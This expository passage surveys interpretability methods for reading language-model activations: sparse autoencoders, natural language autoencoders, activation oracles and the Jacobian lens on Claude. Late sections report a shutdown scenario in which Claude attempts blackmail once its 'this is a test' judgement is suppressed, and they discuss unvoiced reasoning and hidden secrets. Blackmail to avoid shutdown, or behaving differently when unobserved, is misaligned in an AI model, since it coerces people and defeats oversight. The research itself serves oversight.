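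A researcher can sometimes recover a manifold by studying how the entries in an SAE dictionary are arranged. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) mentions earlier work in which a cluster of SAE entries for GPT-2 together traced a cycle of weekdays. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, too, entries with related meanings had similar directions, with Alcatraz close to the Golden Gate Bridge. But a list of active concepts omits this arrangement, so the translation has to describe it as well.

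### More than one dictionary

The same activations can also yield different lists. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one "San Francisco" entry, which split into two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. This effect is called feature splitting. In a related fault, feature absorption, a specific entry takes over some of the cases that a general entry should cover. For example, an entry for dishonesty might not activate on a passage about tax fraud because an entry for tax fraud already covers it.

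Leask and colleagues tested whether an SAE of some size finds canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Reconstruction tended to improve when an entry carried new information, and it got worse when the entry duplicated what was already there. In one comparison on GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 entries in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one, including an entry that responded to the phrase "make sure".

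Larger dictionaries tend to fuse concepts. Suppose a network represents colour and shape separately, and an input is blue and square. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and each has length 1, a dictionary with separate entries uses both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" entry of length 1, pointing halfway between them, rebuilds the same activation at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary can therefore lower its loss by learning nine combinations instead of six basic concepts, although the combinations add no information.

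Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, to test whether those directions were themselves sums of simpler parts. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts labelled science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The breakdown was partial, since the second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance among the directions. Still, a language model given the labels of an entry's parts picked the right entry out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

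Sensible labels don't settle which list is right, because researchers can get them even from networks that contain little to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. They had a language model write a label for each entry, then use the label to judge which marked words the entry actually responded to. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, although the gap was wider for the smallest models.

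One explanation is that a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an entry can respond reliably to one word and be labeled accurately even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't capture. In trained networks, entries in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in random networks they still responded to only one word or a few.

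Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite test, keeping a trained model and restricting the SAE. In one version, they forced every dictionary direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Labels for these entries were nearly as accurate as those for a normal SAE (0.87 against 0.90), and the entries were just as useful for making targeted edits to the model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72). This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it may seem, because the limit leaves a lot of freedom. In the main model's 2,304-dimensional space, an entry can obey it and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any concept, nearly thirty times what chance would typically give. When they froze the directions completely, the FVE of one design fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score of another fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. They present their results as a criticism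 of the usual tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

Defenders of these methods can reply that a description need not be unique to be useful. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption of the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and researchers might likewise choose a different decomposition of a network for each purpose. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task.

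The pluralist reply works for splitting and fusing, because "Einstein" and "famous German scientist" are compatible descriptions, like a road atlas and a street map of the same city. It does not justify omissions, because a decomposition is incomplete if it leaves out concepts at the level of detail it covers. Pluralists also need a way to tell useful decompositions from useless ones. Williams and colleagues propose judging them by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The random baselines suggest that the tests researchers commonly use for this are still too easy to pass.

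### From a list to a sentence

Suppose someone did produce a complete dictionary, with a correct label for each entry. The entries "dog", "bites" and "man" would be active both when the model reads "dog bites man" and when it reads "man bites dog". A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the two activations would be identical if these were the only entries involved. A model that understands the difference must represent it somehow, but the list of three concepts leaves it out.

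One way to keep the difference is to have an entry for each fact, such as "dog bites man". With 1,000 nouns and 100 verbs, the simplest sentences alone would take 100 million entries (1,000 × 1,000 × 100). Having two entries for each noun, such as "dog as the one acting" and "dog as the one acted on", takes only 2,100 entries, including the verbs, and still separates the two sentences. But this fails when the text describes two events. If a dog bites a man while a cat chases a mouse, the list contains two actors, two verbs and two victims, and a reader cannot tell whether the dog did the biting or the chasing.

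The missing structure may be spread across tokens. Each token has its own activation, so who bites whom could depend partly on which token carries which entry and on how attention connects the tokens. An SAE that decomposes one layer's activations token by token does not describe those connections, and the Anthropic team listed attention among the major unsolved obstacles to understanding a model. Williams and colleagues treat it as an open question how vehicles that represent objects and properties combine into vehicles that represent facts.

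When Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3 Sonnet about itself, with questions such as "How do you feel?", one of the most active features represented artificial intelligence that becomes self-aware, escapes human control and threatens humanity. The feature might have been active as part of a threat, or because the model was preparing to explain that it was harmless. They warn against reading too much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies is different from lying. A sentence such as "the assistant denies that it is dangerous" could in principle be more definite than a list of active features, because it has a subject, a verb and a negation.

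## Can internal states be translated into plain English?

A sentence can express relationships such as who bit whom, which a list of concepts cannot, so several research teams have trained language models to describe activations in prose. The best-developed method is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Nobody knows the correct translation of an activation, but an NLA can be trained without one because it also rebuilds the activation from its text, and researchers can compare the result with the original.

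### How a natural language autoencoder works

The method starts with three copies of one language model. The first, the target, produces the activations to be read, and its weights stay fixed. The second, the verbalizer, takes a single activation from the target and writes four or five short passages about it, using up to about 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and produces a list of numbers that should match the activation.

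A language model takes tokens as input, so the researchers give the verbalizer a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector. They insert the activation at one position in the prompt, where a token's vector would normally go. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned formula converts its internal state at the last token into a reconstruction of the activation.

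Write *h* for the activation, *z* for the text and *R*(*z*) for the reconstruction. Training tries to minimise

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where the average covers many activations and the various texts that the verbalizer might write for each.

Since nothing in this formula requires the text to mean what the activation means, the verbalizer could achieve a loss of zero with nonsense that the reconstructor had learned to decode. It could also copy out whatever the target had just read. The reconstructor began as a copy of the target, so on reading the same words it would arrive at nearly the same activation. (The length limit rules out copying a long text in full, but the descriptions do sometimes quote sentences from it.)

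Training goes badly if it begins with unmodified copies of the target, because the verbalizer has never received a deep-layer activation in place of a word and responds with nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start by first training them on examples. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. One passage about Korean history stopped at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentioned the formal style of a historical chronicle, the order of events so far and the need to finish the word "Joseon". The verbalizer learned to write such summaries from the target's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone typically brings the fraction of variance explained (FVE) to between 0.3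 and 0.4.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the version for openly available models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor converts each into numbers. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the one with an error of 0.3 more likely and the one with 0.5 less likely, whether or not either is true. Meanwhile, training adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce its error on these descriptions. To keep the text readable, a KL penalty lowers the verbalizer's reward as its wording moves away from what it would have written at the start.

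The warm start seems essential. In early experiments without it, some runs ended in garbled text even though the FVE kept rising. But its example summaries were guesses by a model that had seen the text and not the activations, and the researchers acknowledge that these summaries introduce unknown biases. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested an extreme case by starting NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on entirely implausible statements. After training, these NLAs reconstructed activations almost as accurately as normal NLAs, although 99.3 per cent of their statements were implausible.

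### Results on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.6, each at a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

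To test whether the descriptions also became more informative, the researchers used settings where they already knew a fact that the activation should contain, and had a second model try to recover it from the description. Scores rose during training on all five tests and for all three Claude models, but some of the gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83 to 86 per cent, evidently because the summaries from the warm start already conveyed most of the information needed to answer them. The researchers suggest that the remaining facts may be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. Opus had a lower FVE than the two Haiku models throughout training but scored best on four of the five tests, although differences between the models make this hard to interpret.

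A language model that read only the original text would do well on all these tests, so they cannot show that an NLA reveals anything new. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for facts that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B, another small open model, to identify the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English, wording each question 32 ways. With nearly all the wordings, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the document itself. The verbalizer may have worked out an answer that Qwen never had, but the evidence must have been in the activations, because the verbalizer saw nothing else. The advantage may not extend to stronger models. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, which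 leaves less for a translation to add.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, which would have destroyed information hidden in odd word choices or in the order of the passages. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on. This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the words, at least for now. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce a code.

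Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially, one by condensing the description to two or three sentences and the other by removing contradictions. The researchers expected this because both rewrites remove information. But the drop from removing contradictions also suggests that contradictory statements help the reconstructor, even though they can't all be true.

### True themes and false details

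The descriptions contain many confabulations, which are fluent but false claims. One description of a model's state partway through a poem about a carrot quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model to check such claims against the input text and found that a substantial share were false. That share stayed roughly the same throughout training.

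Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 got the subject right but named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more often true. Anthropic advises people to read for themes and to look for independent confirmation. This is sensible, but it limits what anyone can learn about a plan, because an alarming plan and a harmless one can have much the same theme, as with "conceal the error from the user" and "conceal the user's password from others".

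When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one, which is a reason to expect training to weed out false claims. However, deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, so related false claims can still help the reconstruction somewhat.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this might work. The source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his name as Kristopher Ellis, then his surname as "Scott Gellell", then his full name as "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but the last two sound a little like Grizzell, and together they indicate that the passage is about someone's real name. A reconstructor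 could use both clues.

Lek and colleagues repeated the NLA training on three open models and got a less favourable result than Anthropic's. As the FVE rose, the descriptions made a larger share of claims that the source text contradicted or failed to support. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, that share ranged from 76 to 93 per cent. Descriptions that were mostly wrong in their details could evidently still identify their source very well, since another model could use them to pick out the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

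Lek and colleagues counted a claim as supported only if the source text stated or implied it. If a description correctly reported that the model was about to write "rabbit", but the text had not yet mentioned one, the claim would count as unsupported, even though this is the kind of thing people want an NLA to reveal. These percentages therefore probably overstate how often the descriptions are false about the model, and nobody can say by how much.

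Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions substantially more accurate by adding a judge, a language model that rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised those it could refute. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they used it only for a short final phase. The judge can check claims about the text but not claims about the model's reasoning, because it has no comparable record of that reasoning.

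### Turning "rabbit" into "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested a description by editing it. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier research had found that Haiku 3.5 already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme at the end of the first line. The NLA's description of Opus at the line break also mentioned a rabbit, so the researchers edited the description to try to change the rhyme.

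1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout the description.
2. The reconstructor converted the original and edited descriptions into two activations.
3. They subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one, which gave a direction Δ in activation space.
4. They added Δ, suitably scaled, to the model's actual activation at the line break and let the model continue.

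In symbols, the activation *h* became

*h* + α ‖*h*‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. At a strength of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions. The most common endings were now "mouse" and "house", in about equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The change worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Even the successes were poor couplets, because "mouse" does not rhyme with "grab it". The edit had removed the planned rhyme without putting a coherent new one in its place. The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus, but on Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where the earlier research had located the planning. They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at another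 layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

A simpler explanation is that the edit made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had been planning. The researchers recognise this possibility, and their experiment with rewarded and penalised even numbers avoids the problem because the edited text did not name the numbers that the model later chose. The couplet experiment also tests only the part of the description that changed. Both versions contained the invented line about a white jacket, so its effect on the reconstructions would largely have cancelled out in the subtraction.

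### Asking an activation questions

Unlike an NLA, an activation oracle lets a person choose what to ask about. It is a language model that answers the person's question, given one or more activations as input. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes how researchers trained such models on questions with known answers, such as whether a text is positive in tone or how a model told to act like a pirate will behave. The oracles also learned to predict the words before or after the point in a text where an activation came from, which requires no human labels.

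In one test, the researchers used a model trained to give hints about a secret word but never say it. They took the model's activations just before its reply and asked the oracle for the word. On three of four tests of hidden knowledge or behaviour, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, even though they had trained only on activations from the original model, before it was given a secret.

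Anthropic concedes that oracles are not exhaustive, because they answer only the questions people think to ask. Oracles may also report conclusions that the model never reached. A model might represent several clues that a user is Irish without ever drawing that conclusion, and an oracle could draw it and attribute it to the model. An NLA's verbalizer could make the same mistake, though no question would prompt it to. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalizers into oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction.

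NLA descriptions can reveal things nobody would have known to ask about. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, Russian appeared in the NLA descriptions well before the reply and before any plausible cue in the prompt. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

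Other researchers have had less success with oracles. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when asked for specifics. Many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing the text near the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* changed the training data to discourage this, which modestly reduced both vague and false answers.

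Chalnev (2026) independently developed nearly the same design as the NLA in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*. He trained one model to turn activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B into at most 128 tokens of text and another to turn the text back into activations. The descriptions were distinctive enough to pick out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7 per cent of cases. But they often kept the structure of a situation and changed who was in it. For a problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

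Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes, simple classifiers he trained directly on the activations. A language model read each description and answered the same question as the probe.

| Question | Probe on the activation | Reader of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense or not? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Positive or negative? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
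| Gender of the person in a biography? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Which of two languages? | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The reader did no better than chance on language because Chalnev had trained the translator only on English. Adding training text in other languages raised the score to 78.5 per cent, still far below the probe. For arithmetic problems such as 4 × 7, a probe could read the first digit of a two-digit answer every time. The descriptions contained that digit about half the time and never gave the full answer. Chalnev's system was smaller than Anthropic's and wrote shorter texts, so these numbers do not carry over to Claude, but they show that a translation can omit facts that are present in the activation and easy to put into words.

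### Translating a difference

A developer who has just retrained a model may care more about what has changed than about everything the model represents. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an NLA can describe the result of subtracting one activation from another, even though it was trained only on whole activations.

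Researchers first tested analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They took the activation for "king", subtracted the activation for "man", added the activation for "woman" and gave the result to the verbalizer. Across many analogies and four open models, 80 to 87 per cent of the descriptions named the fourth word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even when descriptions of the third word's activation alone never mentioned the fourth word, descriptions of the combined activation did so 77 to 82 per cent of the time. This is some of the best evidence that a verbalizer responds to the structure of activations, because no text had produced the combined activation.

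Next, they gave the same prompt to an original model and to a version trained to conceal a secret word, and had the verbalizer describe the difference between the two models' activations. It named most of the secret words they tried, even though the prompts were unrelated to them. The clearest results came from tokens before the user's message. Some successes meant little, because the NLA tended to mention "book" for every model, including those with other secrets. Extra training on differences raised the rate at which descriptions named new secret words from 9 to 36 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 6 to 10 per cent for the larger Gemma 3 12B.

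The method also worked less well when the change was broader than a single word. On models trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or sport, NLAs helped an investigator less, on average, than oracles or an older method did. The descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of the text and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. NLAs still worked after most light retraining of their models, but on a version of Qwen that had undergone heavy further training on code, the reconstructions were too poor to use.

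### What the missing variance could be

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. Part of that is probably lost precision. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most 16.6 bits, so 500 tokens can carry about 8,300 bits, and readable English carries far fewer. An activation of 4,000 16-bit numbers takes up 64,000 bits, though the true gap may be smaller because real activations do not use every combination of values. Still, a short description could mention every concept without conveying exactly how strongly each was present.

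The missing part could also include plain facts, such as the digits in Chalnev's sums or the name Alice. Training rewards the verbalizer for including whatever reduces the error most, and a single digit may reduce it very little. Some facts may be in the text but still count as missing because the reconstructor failed to turn them back into the right numbers. Other missing parts of the activation may have no effect on what the model does, or may carry content the verbalizer cannot put into words. The FVE would be the same in each case.

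A description can also be right in ways that don't raise the FVE. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Suppose the verbalizer correctly describes the activation as horizontal, which leaves only (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The reconstructor must output a vector of length 1. If it outputs (1, 0), the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. With no description, the same output gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other output does better in either case, so the verbalizer's score doesn't improve even though its description rules out half the possibilities.

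Lek and colleagues designed a different training signal to reward such information. They give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, so the word "horizontal" can help it choose between candidates that the noise makes hard to tell apart. On three open models, this method kept most of the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

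The FVE can rise while the descriptions become less useful. Bazzani and Mossing tracked their NLAs over 500 rounds of training. Scores improved on every test in the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique the model might have used to solve a maths problem. The researchers suggest that details more useful for reconstruction had displaced those more useful to a reader.

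The figure also applies to only one layer at a time. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, activations from earlier layers revealed some secret words more reliably than those from the layer the NLA was trained on. Giving the verbalizer 28 layers at once helped, though the reconstructor still had to recover only one of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in texts longer than about ten thousand tokens, because writing hundreds of tokens about each one is so slow. Most activations in a long transcript are therefore never described.

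## How much of a model's processing can it put into words?

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations from outside, but the model can also put some of its internal states into words itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) identifies such states in Anthropic's Claude models. These states account for at most a tenth of the variance in Claude's activations, but Claude relies on them heavily when it works through several steps without writing anything down.

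### How the Jacobian lens works

Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in activation space for every token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. The researchers compute the directions separately for each layer, in three steps.

1. They work out how a small change in the activation at one token would alter the activations at the end of the model, both at that token and at later ones. For small changes the effect is roughly proportional to the change, so a matrix can express it. Mathematicians call this matrix the Jacobian.
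2. They average the matrix over many tokens and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long.
3. They multiply the average by the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token.

Write *h* for an activation in a middle layer, *h*′ for an activation at the end of the model and *W* for the model's own output matrix. Then

*J* = average of ∂*h*′ / ∂*h*

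scores = *W* · norm(*J* *h*)

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model normally applies before its output. To read an activation, the researchers list the tokens with the highest scores.

Averaging over contexts separates what a state is generally about from what it does in one passage. Suppose a change raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of a hundred contexts, and raises the score of "eight" by 3 in only one of them, where the text asks about legs. In that context, "eight" looks like the better label, but the average effect over all hundred is 1 for "spider" and 0.03 for "eight".

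An older method, the logit lens, skips the first two steps and applies the output matrix directly to a middle layer. It works well near the end of a model but often gives gibberish earlier, because later layers change how the model encodes things. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26 of 34, while the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21. In Claude, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. After that it tends to produce words for relevant concepts, and in the last few layers it gives the next word.

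The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so combinations of these directions could probably produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the activations that are sums of a few directions, usually no more than 25, with positive strengths. The directions resemble a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, except that each entry comes with a word attached. They can then split any activation into a J-space part, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder.

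### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before Claude answered, and Claude said "Soccer". The researchers then repeated the test, but moved the strength of the activation along the "Soccer" direction to the "Rugby" direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged. This time Claude said "Rugby".

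In another test, they told Claude that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and they wrote the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected one. When they had implanted nothing, Claude was most likely to name "elephant". This was false as a report of an implanted thought, but "elephant" had been among the top words in the lens while Claude was reading the question. When they added the direction for "lightning" during the question, Claude named lightning instead, and it did not say the word earlier in the reply. Across 100 concepts, Claude named the added one in most trials.

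The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so these directions were bound to have some link to Claude's reports. It was less predictable that the rest of the activation would matter so little. To test this, the researchers found a direction for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that involved the concept. They split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder, then swapped each part separately, both in the naming task and in questions that require an unspoken step.

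| Task | Share of variance in the J-space part | Success when swapping that part | Success when swapping the remainder | Success with the remainder while holding the J-space fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answering from an unspoken step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the naming task, success means the new item became one of Claude's five most likely answers; in the other task, it means the new answer became the most likely one. The remainder has some effect of its own, but the last column, which matters most, shows that nearly all of this effect disappears when the researchers stop the remainder from changing the J-space later in processing.

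Claude can also bring a concept into the J-space when asked. The researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting, and "orange" ranked first in the J-space across a range of layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. The copied sentence showed no sign of either task. But Claude's control is weaker than these examples suggest. For concepts and sums like these, mentioning the target in the prompt was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and telling Claude to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling Claude not to think about something had much the same effect as mentioning it.

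### Replacing an unspoken step

Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, which requires first working out that the animal is a spider. The lens found "spider" in Claude's middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, such a swap produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

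Claude apparently uses the unspoken step before it has worked out the answer. Swaps of the step took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction simply contains a bit of "6".

The same replacement can change several answers at once. The researchers gave Claude prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and swapped "France" for "China" the same way each time. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the currency became the yuan. If Claude represented the country separately for each kind of question, one swap should not have changed all the answers.

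The ordinary swap worked in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers. It worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers. Doubling the swap's strength raised the total to 101. *J-Space* sensibly treats these results as good evidence that different operations reuse one representation, but not that the representation fully controls the answer. Most failures occurred where the original concept was already weak in the J-space. Claude may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in a form that does not match the directions for number words.

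### What survives when researchers block the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also blocked the J-space more broadly. At each token, across a band of layers, they removed the ten most active directions from the activation. They kept the directions for any word Claude was about to say, to disrupt its reasoning and not just its speech.

Claude still wrote fluently, judged whether a review was positive, found answers in a passage and did well on multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to near zero under the heaviest blocking. Claude also did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on summaries, translation, analogies and sonnets.

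This removes only ten directions per token, so Anthropic overstates it by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely. Claude's score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was among those that dropped below Haiku's, so Anthropic also goes too far in listing the recall of simple facts among the abilities that do not involve the J-space. Claude could still pick a fact from a list of options but was much worse at producing one unaided. This may be because trivia questions often describe their subject indirectly, so answering them takes an unspoken step.

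More targeted tests show the same division within a single piece of information. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It could still tell that someone had inserted a French sentence.

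In the Spanish passages, the name of the language was in the J-space during every task, even when Claude didn't need it there. But no numbers appeared in the lens while Claude was tracking how many characters it had written in order to break lines at the right width, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46 without the swap and 65 with it.

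### A small share of the variance

*J-Space* reports that the J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance, after a correction for what the same number of random directions would explain. The paper notes that this figure is neither a share of the model's dimensions nor a measure of information. Still, it strengthens the earlier worry about the fraction of variance explained (FVE). A translation with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, at least three times the J-space's share, so it could miss the J-space entirely. NLAs evidently capture some of it, since they pick up planned rhymes and suspicions of being tested, but nobody could have learned that from their FVE.

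The model's weights help explain how the J-space can have such a large effect despite being so small. In the middle layers, the next layer amplifies a typical J-space direction up to about ten times as strongly as a random one. A few attention heads also specialise in copying J-space content to later tokens. When the researchers switched these heads off, Claude named an implanted concept in 9 per cent of trials instead of 54 per cent.

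The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of conscious access in the human brain, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed that theory, consider the J-space an important step for interpretability whatever its relation to consciousness. They accept that its contents are available for both report and flexible reasoning. Typically 25 directions are active at once, but they doubt that these are 25 separate concepts, because many may be facets of one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer.

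Processing outside the J-space is the difficulty for safety. Gurnee and colleagues warn that, with enough training, a harmful behaviour might become automatic, as line-breaking has, and leave no trace in the J-space. They recommend using the lens alongside other checks and do not claim that every sophisticated plan must pass through the J-space.

### Written reasoning as a partial record

A model's chain of thought already gives developers a written record of much of its reasoning. The blocking experiment gives some evidence that the model uses this text to reach its answers. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, blocking the J-space hurt Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The researchers attribute this to Claude writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. This fits Nanda's expectation that a model working at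 the limit of its ability will need to write out its steps.

However, a model can do shorter reasoning without writing it out. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 directly, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers. A chain of thought would not have to mention any of these numbers, or a brief judgement about whether a situation is real.

Gurnee and colleagues tested such a judgement with a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before Claude wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Claude's written reasoning called the situation a test in 71 per cent of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for about thirty words such as "fake" and "simulation", Claude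 mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180. Claude's written reasoning therefore often mentioned a judgement that affected its behaviour, but left it out in 29 per cent of the original runs.

Text can also contradict a model's internal state. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it had rejected. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the lens, yet Claude still argued for the option they had given it in 88 per cent of cases. When they started its reply with a plain factual error or an implausible preference attributed to someone else, it argued for the mistake only 3 per cent of the time. They interpret the "BUT" as an objection that Claude does not voice. One word is weak evidence of an objection, but readers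 could not have inferred from the text that the word was there.

Asking the model how it reached an answer may not fill the gaps. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to how it had added them. They note that people also invent reasons for choices they never made. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that what a model can report about its own processing has similar limits, though they don't think anyone has documented this well enough yet.

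### What is in the remainder?

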